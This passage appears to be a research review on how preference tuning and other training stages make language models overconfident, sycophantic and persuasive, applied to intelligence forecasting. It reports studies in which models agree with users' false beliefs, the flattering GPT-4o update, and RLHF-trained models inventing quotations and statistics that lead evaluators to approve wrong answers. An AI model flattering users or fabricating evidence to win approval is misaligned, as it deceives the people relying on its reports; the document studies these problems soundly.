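Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points create confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this on four leading models from late 2025, with 4,326 questions. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At the two strictest settings, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored better by never answering.

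This reform would improve the decision to answer, but an intelligence assessment also has to express how likely the answer is. An assistant that puts the chance of a missile test at 65% should answer under a penalty of 1 and decline under a penalty of 3. If it answered, it could write "will" without losing any points, and if it declined, the customer would learn nothing about Torvia. Writing "likely" earns no extra credit under either penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately simplified responses to correct, incorrect and "I don't know", which leaves out hedged wording.

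Their argument also gives only limited support to the case against preference tuning, because they blame graded tests for the problem. If they are right, an assistant could still guess even if developers replaced every rater.

### A tilt towards agreement

The mathematics of amplification applies to agreement as well as confidence. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse cases in which a user states a false belief and the model can endorse or correct it. Using the same optimum, they prove that training increases agreement when the average of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's answers is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Comparing average rewards is enough when training is light, but when it is intense, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh many mediocre ones.

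Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, the only comparisons that can create it. For each such pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, then average over all the pairs. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers receive a higher reward on average whenever this mean log-odds is positive.

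Counting which answer wins more often can wrongly predict the effect of training, because a few strong rejections of the agreeing answer can outweigh a widespread mild preference for it. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 10% do in the tenth, perhaps because the error there is dangerous. Agreement wins nine of the ten pairs and 50.5% of all votes. In log-odds, however, the nine mild preferences contribute about +0.20 each and the strong one −2.20, so the average is slightly negative and light training would reduce agreement.

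Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreeing with a user's mistake earns a higher reward than correcting it. They added remarks such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong, to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Corrections had the higher average reward on most questions, but agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40%.

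They next had a model produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more likely to agree with the user where the rewards favoured agreement, and less likely where they favoured correction. This is good evidence that the sign of the reward gap predicts the direction of change. A preference-tuned model also agreed with users more often overall than the model it started from, even though the rewards favoured correction on most questions. This may be because the gaps were larger on the questions where the rewards favoured agreement, or because the starting model's answers to those questions were less settled.

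The proofs hold for any measurable behaviour, so they could also be applied to stating a forecast without hedging, rather than agreeing with the user. However, the experiments measured only agreement, on questions with known answers.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that the tilt will be stronger when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. If they are right, an agency that fine-tuned an assistant on analysts' ratings of answers to their own questions would run a greater risk than one that used independent raters.

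### Rival causes

An assistant may sound overconfident because it is imitating its training text, regardless of what raters prefer. In Kesselman's count of probability words in intelligence estimates, "will" was by far the most common. Reference works and obituaries state birthdays without qualification, so a model that invents a birthday will tend to state it the same way. Kalai and colleagues show that a model will invent such facts even if its training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

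The chat format could also hide uncertainty. A base model may continue a question with a forum thread in which people disagree. A chat assistant has to reply at once and in a single voice, and its developers have usually trained it on example replies that do the same. Even if its internal probabilities are split 65 to 35 between two answers, the user sees only one and would have to ask several times to notice the split.

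Verifiable-reward training usually gives credit only for correct answers, which creates the same incentive to guess as the graded tests. This matters more as developers rely more on such training.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists preference rewards and binary grading together as sources of overconfidence, along with fine-tuning that sharpens a model's probabilities. The causes can easily operate together, but they predict that overconfidence will first appear at different stages:

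| Cause | When overconfidence should appear |
|---|---|
| Imitation of confident prose | already in the base model |
| Chat format and example replies | after instruction tuning, or when a base model has to answer in chat format |
| Raters' taste for confident text | after preference tuning, especially where confident answers earn higher rewards |
| Correctness-only rewards | after verifiable-reward training, even without human preferences |

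Researchers can test these predictions by comparing the same model at successive stages of training, although the tests are cleaner if developers release a copy from each stage.

### What the equations leave open

These equations don't show whether raters favour confident forecasts, and the experiments on readers have produced conflicting results. The leading developers keep most of their preference data private, and the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues used may not resemble those used to train commercial assistants.

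The size of the tilt matters just as much, and small errors in measuring it can reverse the prediction. In the Torvia example with β at 0.1, if 45% of raters prefer the flat version, training cuts its use from 20% to 3%. If 55% prefer it, training raises its use to 65%. A survey of 100 raters would be too small to distinguish these cases reliably.

Even if preference training were shown to raise stated confidence, that would not prove it worsens calibration. A model that started out as underconfident as the Canadian analysts would be better calibrated if it were somewhat more confident.

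## Comparisons of models before and after feedback training

If preference tuning makes assistants sound surer than they should, a copy of a model saved after the tuning should sound surer than one saved before it. Developers seldom release both copies, but researchers have found enough public pairs to compare. Some have also altered the reward used in tuning to see whether the model's confidence changes.

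### Internal probabilities after tuning

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) mainly covers base models, but it includes one of the earliest comparisons with a preference-tuned version. The tuned model's internal probabilities looked "very miscalibrated". This didn't surprise the researchers, because reinforcement learning concentrates a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

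They could largely undo the damage by adjusting a single setting, the temperature. Raising it flattens all of a model's probabilities by the same rule. With two possible answers, the temperature they used (2.5) raises the odds to the power of 0.4. A probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, becomes about 86%, and 95% becomes about 76%. Mandel and Barnes corrected the Canadian analysts' forecasts in the opposite direction, raising the odds to the power of 2.2.

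The same temperature setting worked on several unrelated tests. The tuned model had apparently kept much of the base model's ranking of answers by likelihood but exaggerated the differences between them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier training might do damage that no temperature setting could correct.

OpenAI published a similar comparison for a leading commercial model in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and later training made its calibration worse. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public documents for nine newer releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They call the GPT-4 report "a notable earlier exception". Most of the later evidence therefore comes from smaller models that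 anyone can download.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked five preference-tuned models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, to state how likely their answers were to be right. The stated figures were typically better calibrated than the models' internal probabilities, often with about half the error. GPT-4's stated figures were better even after the researchers adjusted the temperature. This is good news for readers who see only the text. But all five models had already been tuned, so the experiment didn't measure how tuning affected their stated confidence.

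### Confidence ratings on identical answers

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the stated confidence of two small open models before and after preference tuning. The models' developers had tuned one with a reward model and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method of training directly on raters' choices. Each version answered common-sense questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions used a broad range of ratings, while the tuned versions mostly gave ratings near the top.

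Leng and colleagues suspected that the reward caused this. They took a public collection of paired answers, in which one of each pair is labelled as better, and added random confidence ratings to the ends of the answers. High ratings were between 7 and 10 and low ones between 0 and 3. An instruction explained the scale. They then ran four tests:

| Answers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Better answer and worse answer, no ratings | the better answer usually scored higher |
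| Better answer with a low rating, worse answer with a high one | the worse answer scored higher much more often |
| Better answer with a high rating, same answer with a low one | the high rating consistently scored higher |
| Worse answer with a high rating, same answer with a low one | the high rating consistently scored higher |

The last test, which produced the most damaging result, compared two texts that gave the same poor answer but ended with different confidence ratings. The text with a rating of 9 out of 10 received a higher reward than the one with a rating of 2. This was true for both an ordinary reward model and a DPO-tuned model used as a scorer.

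Raters may not have directly taught the reward models to favor high confidence ratings. Leng and colleagues note that the preference data generally contain no confidence ratings, so the models must have extended some broader pattern to them. That pattern could be raters' preference for assertive text, or it could come from the reward models' earlier training on ordinary text, where a 9 out of 10 usually accompanies praise.

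### Correcting the reward

If the reward causes overconfidence, correcting the reward should reduce the assistant's overconfidence. Leng and colleagues tried two corrections that don't require anyone to check whether answers are true.

The first, PPO-M, further trained the reward model on pairs of answers with high and low confidence ratings attached. The reward model learned to score the better answer higher when it carried a high rating than when it carried a low one, and to do the reverse for the worse answer.

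The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. The training program removes the confidence rating, scores the remaining text, and compares that score with a running average of recent ones. It then adjusts the reward according to the stated confidence s, on a scale from 0 to 1:

new reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (s − 0.5)

If an answer scores one point above the average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward, and a stated confidence of 0.2 subtracts 0.6. If it scores one point below the average, a confidence of 0.9 subtracts 0.8 and a confidence of 0.2 adds 0.6.

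They applied both corrections to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, open models with about 8 and 7 billion adjustable numbers. These are the expected calibration errors for Llama 3, in percentage points, when it answered without reasoning first:

| Questions | Before preference tuning | Ordinary tuning | Tuning with confidence prompts | Same prompts, corrected reward model (PPO-M) | Adjusted reward (PPO-C) |
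|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86 | 88 | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| Science | 9 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Common sense | 21 | 17 | 22 | 12 | 5 |
| Common misconceptions | 46 | 43 | 55 | 40 | 35 |
| Counting objects | 51 | 51 | 50 | 48 | 44 |
| Professional knowledge | 43 | 41 | 50 | 38 | 33 |

Comparing the third and fourth columns gives the best causal test. Both training runs started from the same model and used the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence rating, so only the reward model differed. Correcting the reward model reduced the error on all six sets of questions, by an average of 8 points. The result for Mistral was the same, also with an average reduction of 8 points. Accuracy never changed by more than 3 points, so the models stated their confidence more accurately while giving roughly the same answers.

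Besides removing a bias, the corrected reward model trained the assistant to lower its confidence in poor answers, which may explain some of the improvement. The second and third columns help separate the two effects, because both use the faulty reward model but only the third includes prompts that ask for ratings. Once the reward model could score the ratings, Llama 3's error rose on five of the six sets, by as much as 12 points. Mistral's rose on four, by smaller amounts.

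The table also shows that preference tuning did not cause all of the overconfidence. Llama 3 was badly overconfident before tuning. It got only 12% of the school maths questions right then, so an error of 86 points means that it gave high confidence for nearly all its answers. Ordinary tuning then reduced the error on four of the six sets, even though Leng and colleagues describe calibration as getting worse. In each of those four, the error fell by slightly less than accuracy rose, which suggests that the model became more accurate and a little more confident. Mistral's error rose on five sets, but by less than 2 points each time.

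In these experiments, the harm came mainly from tuning in which the reward model scored explicit confidence ratings. The corrections would not make models good forecasters either. In the PPO-C formula, the reward is linear in the stated confidence, s, so the best strategy is to claim 100% when an answer will probably beat the average and 0% when it probably won't. A model that is 65% sure therefore never gains by saying so. This objection does not cover later training methods that score probabilities properly.

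Adding similar comparisons to DPO also worked on five of the six sets, but the error on science questions rose from 1 to 10 points. The reward corrections barely affected general quality. On a standard test of conversational ability, Llama 3 scored 8.00 after ordinary tuning, 8.05 with the corrected reward model and 7.87 with the adjusted reward.

### Hedges, strengtheners and plain statements

Intelligence assessments express most of their uncertainty in sentences, which reward models routinely score. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the training stage at which models stop hedging. They compared base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions of GPT-3, and the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges, such as "I'm not sure", than strengtheners, such as "I'm certain". The preference-tuned models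 used more strengtheners than hedges.

Zhou and colleagues then gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of an answer. These were the average scores:

| Opening | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Plain, such as "It's" | 4.03 |
| Strengthened, such as "I'm certain it's" | 0.82 |
| Hedged, such as "I think it's" | −1.86 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to raters choosing the plain one 99.7% of the time. The reward model also scored plain openings far above strengthened ones, so it wasn't simply rewarding expressions of certainty.

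Readers, however, treat plain statements as certain. In an experiment with 25 people, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that explicitly expressed confidence. When an answer opened with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A plain forecast such as "Torvia will test a missile" would thus be in the style that earns the highest reward, and readers would treat it as certain.

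Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and strengtheners in the four preference datasets used to train the reward model, to see whether human raters also scored hedged texts lower. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than towards certainty.

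That conclusion needs some care, because raters also chose plain texts over strengthened ones by a margin of 9%, so hedges and strengtheners did equally badly against plain text. The evidence that raters especially dislike hedges comes from comparing hedged texts with strengthened ones. Raters may also have rejected some hedged answers because they were wrong. When Zhou and colleagues had nine assistants from 2023 answer multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the strengthened ones. If hedged texts in the preference data were also correct less often, a rater who cared only about accuracy would have chosen fewer of them too.

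The raters also penalized hedging much less than the reward model did. They chose plain text over hedged text about 52–55% of the time, depending on how one reads the 9% figure. The reward model may have scored hedges so low because it was given only the openings of answers, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" followed by nothing is a poor answer. But preference tuning can amplify even a small majority, as the earlier calculations for Torvia showed, so it could still remove many hedges when raters dislike them only mildly.

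Many of these hedges express the writer's self-doubt. Gaertig and Simmons found that people dislike self-doubt more than uncertainty about an event. Zhou and colleagues did not test estimative language in full assessments, so the reward for a sentence such as "Torvia is likely to test a missile" could be quite different from −1.86.

In one experiment, misplaced confidence had lasting effects. Groups of 25 people played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an invented assistant. When the assistant gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, participants made the right decision in 86% of the rounds where its wording was accurate, compared with 98% when it hedged five correct answers instead.

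### Winning approval for wrong answers

Preference tuning can also change how well a model argues. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate a model's work before and after reinforcement learning. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

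Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for the reading task. One came from people's judgments of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the other from votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site. They had no such data for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to roughly imitate how students checked code. The programming result is therefore evidence about weak checking in general, and only indirectly about preference tuning.

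| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6 points | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, chatbot users' votes | 9 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14 points | 30% | 48% |

Evaluators approved more of the work after training, but the share that was correct barely changed. When the reward was based on judgments of arguments, evaluators' error rate in the reading task rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than chance. They also became fully confident in more of the wrong answers.

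Both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model did it more convincingly. On a question about free access to academic journals, the original model offered a general argument for the wrong answer. The trained model supported the same answer with quotations, named researchers and economic figures, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. This is a serious concern for intelligence work because an invented source can make a draft appear to meet the sourcing standard.

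Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on whether the work was actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. The problem was therefore rewards that only approximated correctness, not reinforcement learning itself.

The evaluators had three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), which is too little time to read them carefully. An analyst with an afternoon and access to the sources should catch more errors. The models also had to pick an answer and defend it, so the experiment measured persuasiveness and gave them little reason to state their doubts.

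A related problem appeared at a much larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

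The case is good evidence that user ratings can make an assistant's behavior worse without the developer noticing before release. It is weaker evidence of how much of the change the ratings caused, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no version that differed only in the ratings. The complaints were also about flattery and agreement, which can occur without any change in how a model states probabilities.

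### Are base models already overconfident?

If assistants only imitate the confident prose in their training text, base models should be overconfident too. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and treated the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

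Nearly all the base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered without reasoning first, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Tuned models were often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues could separate the stages for Mistral 7B because they had a base copy, an instruction-tuned copy and one that had also gone through DPO. The DPO copy was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. At least for this model, the preference step harmed calibration more than training on example replies did. DPO also had the worst calibration of the methods compared in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025).

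Step-by-step reasoning also worsened the base models' calibration, but it made them underconfident rather than overconfident on school maths problems. Their most common answer was nearly always right, even though many of the 50 attempts gave a different one. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on these problems and overconfident on harder ones. Nakkiran and colleagues think that base models are calibrated only when they can predict their likely answers before they start writing, which is difficult when they have not yet worked through the problem. In a test on Qwen models, those that could learn to make this prediction more easily were better calibrated.

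These results show that base models are not overconfident when judged across repeated answers. But a user sees only one answer, and imitation of the training text could still explain why that answer expresses no uncertainty.

Stated confidence in base models gives a more direct answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models before and after tuning. They also ran the tuned versions without the usual chat format, to see how much of the problem came from the format itself. They asked about each of the four options in every multiple-choice question, including the wrong ones, so a model that claimed 80% confidence in everything would do very badly. Averaged over the six models, the calibration errors in percentage points were:

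| Measure of confidence | Base model | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal probability of each option | 6 | 19 | 22 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 55 | 61 |
| Words, from "very low" to "very high" | 34 | 45 | 50 |

Tuning caused most of the error in internal probabilities. About two thirds of the final error in stated confidence was already in the base models, although some of it may only reflect their difficulty in following the request. The chat format made results somewhat worse on every measure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared models only before and after the whole tuning process, so they can't separate the effects of example replies, preferences and other rewards.

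The models' stated percentages were much worse here than their internal probabilities, whereas Tian and colleagues found the reverse. This may be because Tian and colleagues asked models how sure they were of their answers, while here the models also had to recognize wrong options.

### More confidence in their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have written it. They showed tuned models the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, it averaged 18 points higher for their "own" answers. When they stated it in words, the gap was 27 points. GPT-5.2, a larger commercial model, had gaps of 11 and 22 points. The models' confidence in four options, only one of which could be right, added up to well over 100% in both cases,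 and the total was higher for answers presented as their own.

Moving a model's answer into the user's message reduced the average calibration error for stated percentages by 18 points, with no further training. This suggests that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. An analyst could try something similar by opening a new conversation and asking the assistant to assess a draft as someone else's work.

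Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast this with sycophancy, which should make models more confident in a user's answer. But the user's message presented the answer as part of a quiz question, without saying that the user believed it. An analyst who writes "I think Torvia is bluffing" puts much more pressure on the assistant to agree, so the two problems can easily coexist. The experiment also can't show whether preference tuning created the gap, because it did not compare the base models in this way.

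### Confidence without any raters

Verifiable-reward training can also raise a model's confidence, without raters who prefer confident prose. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. Its average confidence on difficult competition problems rose from about 88% to above 98%.

Ma and colleagues explain this the same way as amplification in preference tuning. The resulting tendency toward certainty can carry over to problems that the model gets wrong.

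The rise from 88% to 98% appears to describe internal probabilities, since the overconfidence figures that accompany it match those that Ma and colleagues give for internal probabilities elsewhere. Stated confidence moved differently. Their measure of overconfidence looks only at groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy. Across five sets of maths problems, it changed as follows:

| Kind of confidence | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
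|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal probability | 31 points | 36 points | 49% | 60% |
| Stated confidence | 43 points | 36 points | 46% | 57% |

The model's stated confidence therefore exceeded its accuracy by less after the training, largely because it solved more problems. The overall calibration error fell for both kinds of confidence. Ma and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that correctness-only rewards sharpen internal probabilities, but it does not show that these rewards make a model's written claims more overconfident. Qwen3-8B had also been extensively tuned before this training began, so some of its initial overconfidence may have come from preference tuning.

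### From quiz answers to assessments

Nearly all these comparisons use questions with short answers that can be marked right or wrong. The best causal tests, by Leng and colleagues and Wen and colleagues, use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Small models make more mistakes than the leading assistants, so the same habit of claiming 95% confidence produces a larger calibration error. The habit does no harm on a quiz if a leading assistant really is right 95% of the time, but it could do great harm in a forecast about Torvia.

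Wen and colleagues came closest to intelligence analysis by studying arguments about a long text, but they measured whether people believed the arguments, not how the models worded uncertainty. An intelligence assessment may contain twenty judgments, each with its own likelihood, sources and assumptions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that researchers have not agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for this kind of open-ended text.

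A more direct test would give the same set of reports to versions of a model from before and after preference tuning, and ask each to assess events whose outcomes are known but absent from the training text. Evaluators could score the forecasts against the outcomes and grade the wording against ICD 203. Leading developers are best placed to run this test because outsiders can rarely obtain both versions of their models.

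## Tests of how assistants use and calibrate probability language

Most analysts will only work with finished assistants. Tests of these assistants can show whether a model's "likely" matches what its reader will understand, and how often the events it calls likely happen. They can't show whether a habit came from preference tuning or something else.

### What models take the words to mean

In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) put 17 probability phrases into short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us". They asked several models for the probability of each event and compared the answers with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's median answer matched people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". It differed clearly on 12 of the 17 phrases, including "probable" and "unlikely" (by 10 percentage points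 each) and "likely" (by 15). The less capable GPT-3.5 differed on 11 phrases, and its answers were usually closer to people's than GPT-4's were.

The journal npj Complexity later published the study. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance when a reader assumes about 65%. On the ICD 203 scale, 80% is the boundary between "likely" and "very likely".

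Part of this gap may come from the test sentences. One says that a museum "likely" gets crowded on weekends, which is already true of many museums. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Catarina Belem and colleagues found that models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it was attached to a statement the model believed. People did this too, but much less. An assistant that turns another agency's "likely" into a number could therefore shift the estimate towards its own view.

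Tang and colleagues also varied the subject of the sentences and the language. When the subject was "he" or "she", the GPT models' answers varied less from sentence to sentence and were sometimes all the same number. Kejriwal's summary links this to changing "he" to "she", but the 2024 preprint found almost no difference between the two. Language had a larger effect. Translating the sentences into Chinese moved the estimates for "highly likely" by 10 points for both GPT models, and those for "we doubt" by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 for GPT-3.5. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which may explain the size of that shift. Even so, a service that gives foreign-language reports to an assistant can't assume that a translated phrase will convey the same probability.

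In a separate test, GPT-4 had to choose the probability words itself. For example, it saw 20 measured heights, 12 of them below 99, and had to pick a term for how likely the next was to be below 99: "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not". It did much better than chance. It also rarely switched to a weaker word when the data justified a stronger one, but this was mostly because it kept choosing the same word. Asking it to reason step by step helped on only one of the four measures of consistency.

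### The trouble with "unlikely"

Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 11 probability expressions, each without a surrounding sentence, and asked for a number from 0 to 100 for each. They compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages of people's answers in 20 older studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. They differed most from people on "possible", which the models put at 51% on average and people at 37%.

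The models also assign somewhat higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative words. The study's abstract highlights the negative words, but the extra shift for those words averaged only 2.1 points, and Petridis and colleagues call it "suggestive rather than established".

They report how far the averages for opposite words add up to 100. For "likely" and "unlikely", the total was about 96 for the models and 85 for people. Since people's averages were 69% and 16%, and the models' shift was larger for "unlikely", the models must have put "unlikely" at roughly 21–27% and "likely" at 69–74%. The same arithmetic gives ranges for the "very" pair, assuming that the models read neither word lower than people did:

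| Term | People's average | Models' average | ICD 203 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 85% | 85–88% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 69% | 69–74% | 55–80% |
| Even chance | 50% | about 50% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 16% | 21–27% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 8% | 8–11% | 5–20% |
| Possible | 37% | 51% | not on the scale |

The probabilities that the models assign to "unlikely" fit the official standard better than those people assign. This doesn't help the customer, who may take the word to mean 16% when the assistant uses it for 25%.

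The probability the models attach to "likely" is also much closer to people's here than GPT-4's was in Tang and colleagues' sentences. That fits the idea that the sentences inflated the earlier gap, although the two studies used different models and human surveys.

### From a number to a word and back

An assistant that drafts assessments has to turn a probability into a word, and a second assistant may later have to turn the word back into a probability. Petridis and colleagues simulated this by giving each model a number, asking for a word that described it, and then asking in a separate query what number the word meant. A model that always answered 50, regardless of the input, would be off by 25 points on average.

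GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and GPT-5 by 4.6. If an analyst always picked the correct ICD 203 term and the reader always took the midpoint of its range, the reader would still be off by about 4.7 points on average, because the ranges are wide. The best models, which were free to choose their own words, therefore had no more error than perfect use of the official scale would produce. Human readers could still interpret those words differently.

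Smaller models did far worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15 points, and GPT-5.4 nano and three small open models did slightly worse than always answering 50. One of these, Mistral 7B, did no better than chance. Another small model, Gemma 4 8B, chose about three different words when given the same number five times. An agency that runs a small model on its own secure computers, as some may have to, should check the model's accuracy and consistency before trusting its wording.

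### How good are the forecasts?

Forecasting tournaments come closest to analysts' questions, because they ask about elections, wars and economies before the outcomes are known. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in such tournaments. ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test, takes half its questions from data series such as share prices and conflict counts, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which publish a running estimate of each event's probability. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

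"Statistically level" means that the test could not rule out equal accuracy. The institute also cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the comparison with newer questions relies on extrapolation. This is the main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. The institute planned to collect a new round of human predictions in autumn 2026.

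The market questions have another weakness. In a pseudonymous analysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) points out that entrants receive the market's current price along with the question. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 entrants had scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and none had clearly beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Questions from intelligence customers usually have no market price to copy.

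Results from the forecasting platform Metaculus are less favorable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses up to May 2026, reports that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons, most recently in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals' lead was larger in the last two comparisons than in the first two, although bots improved over the period. On a separate running leaderboard, professionals were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd among 1,130 people, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions, so a good deal of its overall rank came from answering more questions than most people did.

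The best AI systems now forecast public events better than most people and perhaps as well as the best human forecasters. The claims that they match the best forecasters are newer than most of the Metaculus comparisons, so both can be right.

### Calibration on world events

These rankings measure overall accuracy, and a system can rank well even if its calibration is poor. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel, who found leading models systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Most scored worse than they would have by giving every event the same probability, the base rate.

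The Metaculus synthesis reports that statistically recalibrating bots' forecasts improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Removing a steady error of 13 percentage points, which was also the Canadian analysts' typical error, would improve a bot's score by about the same amount. The Canadians were underconfident, but the Brier gain alone doesn't show whether the bots were too.

Models can also differ in calibration when they agree about what will happen. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches from the same instructions. They found differences in calibration and in the quality of the models' bets even where the predictions did not differ. An agency that chose its assistant by counting correct predictions would miss these differences.

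Poor calibration is easier to repair when a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested for this separation by having GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium classify sentences and rate their confidence on a five-point scale. The ratings did so, but less well than the models' task performance would have allowed. On one task, Mistral Medium used almost exclusively two of the five levels. US analysts who choose "moderate" confidence by default have a similar problem, because a level applied to nearly everything gives the customer little information.

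### Where forecasts fail

Overall scores can hide large differences between subjects. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models on 150 prediction-market questions from the first half of 2025, 25 on each of six topics. In the first test, without news, GPT-5 got 84% of the geopolitics questions right, with a calibration error of 9 percentage points. It got 52% right on sports, with an error of 26 points, and 56% on finance, with an error of 20.

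This looks reassuring for intelligence work, but one more right or wrong answer would change the accuracy by four points. Also, many geopolitical questions ask whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline, and a forecaster can do well on those by usually saying no.

Karkar and Chopra then gave the models up to ten news extracts from before each question opened. GPT-5's calibration error fell from 20 to 14 points on finance but rose from 9 to 16 on geopolitics, with no change in accuracy. In one example, a model without news was 85% confident that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that such tariffs were "likely", it wrongly predicted, with 65% confidence, that they would. In another, the model switched from reading "MATS" as a training programme to reading it as a trucking show with the same initials, because most of the extracts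 were about trucks.

An analyst's files contain many more rumours than a news search does, and some come from adversaries who want the analyst to believe them. The tariff example suggests that an assistant may give speculation too much weight, even when its first estimate was sound.

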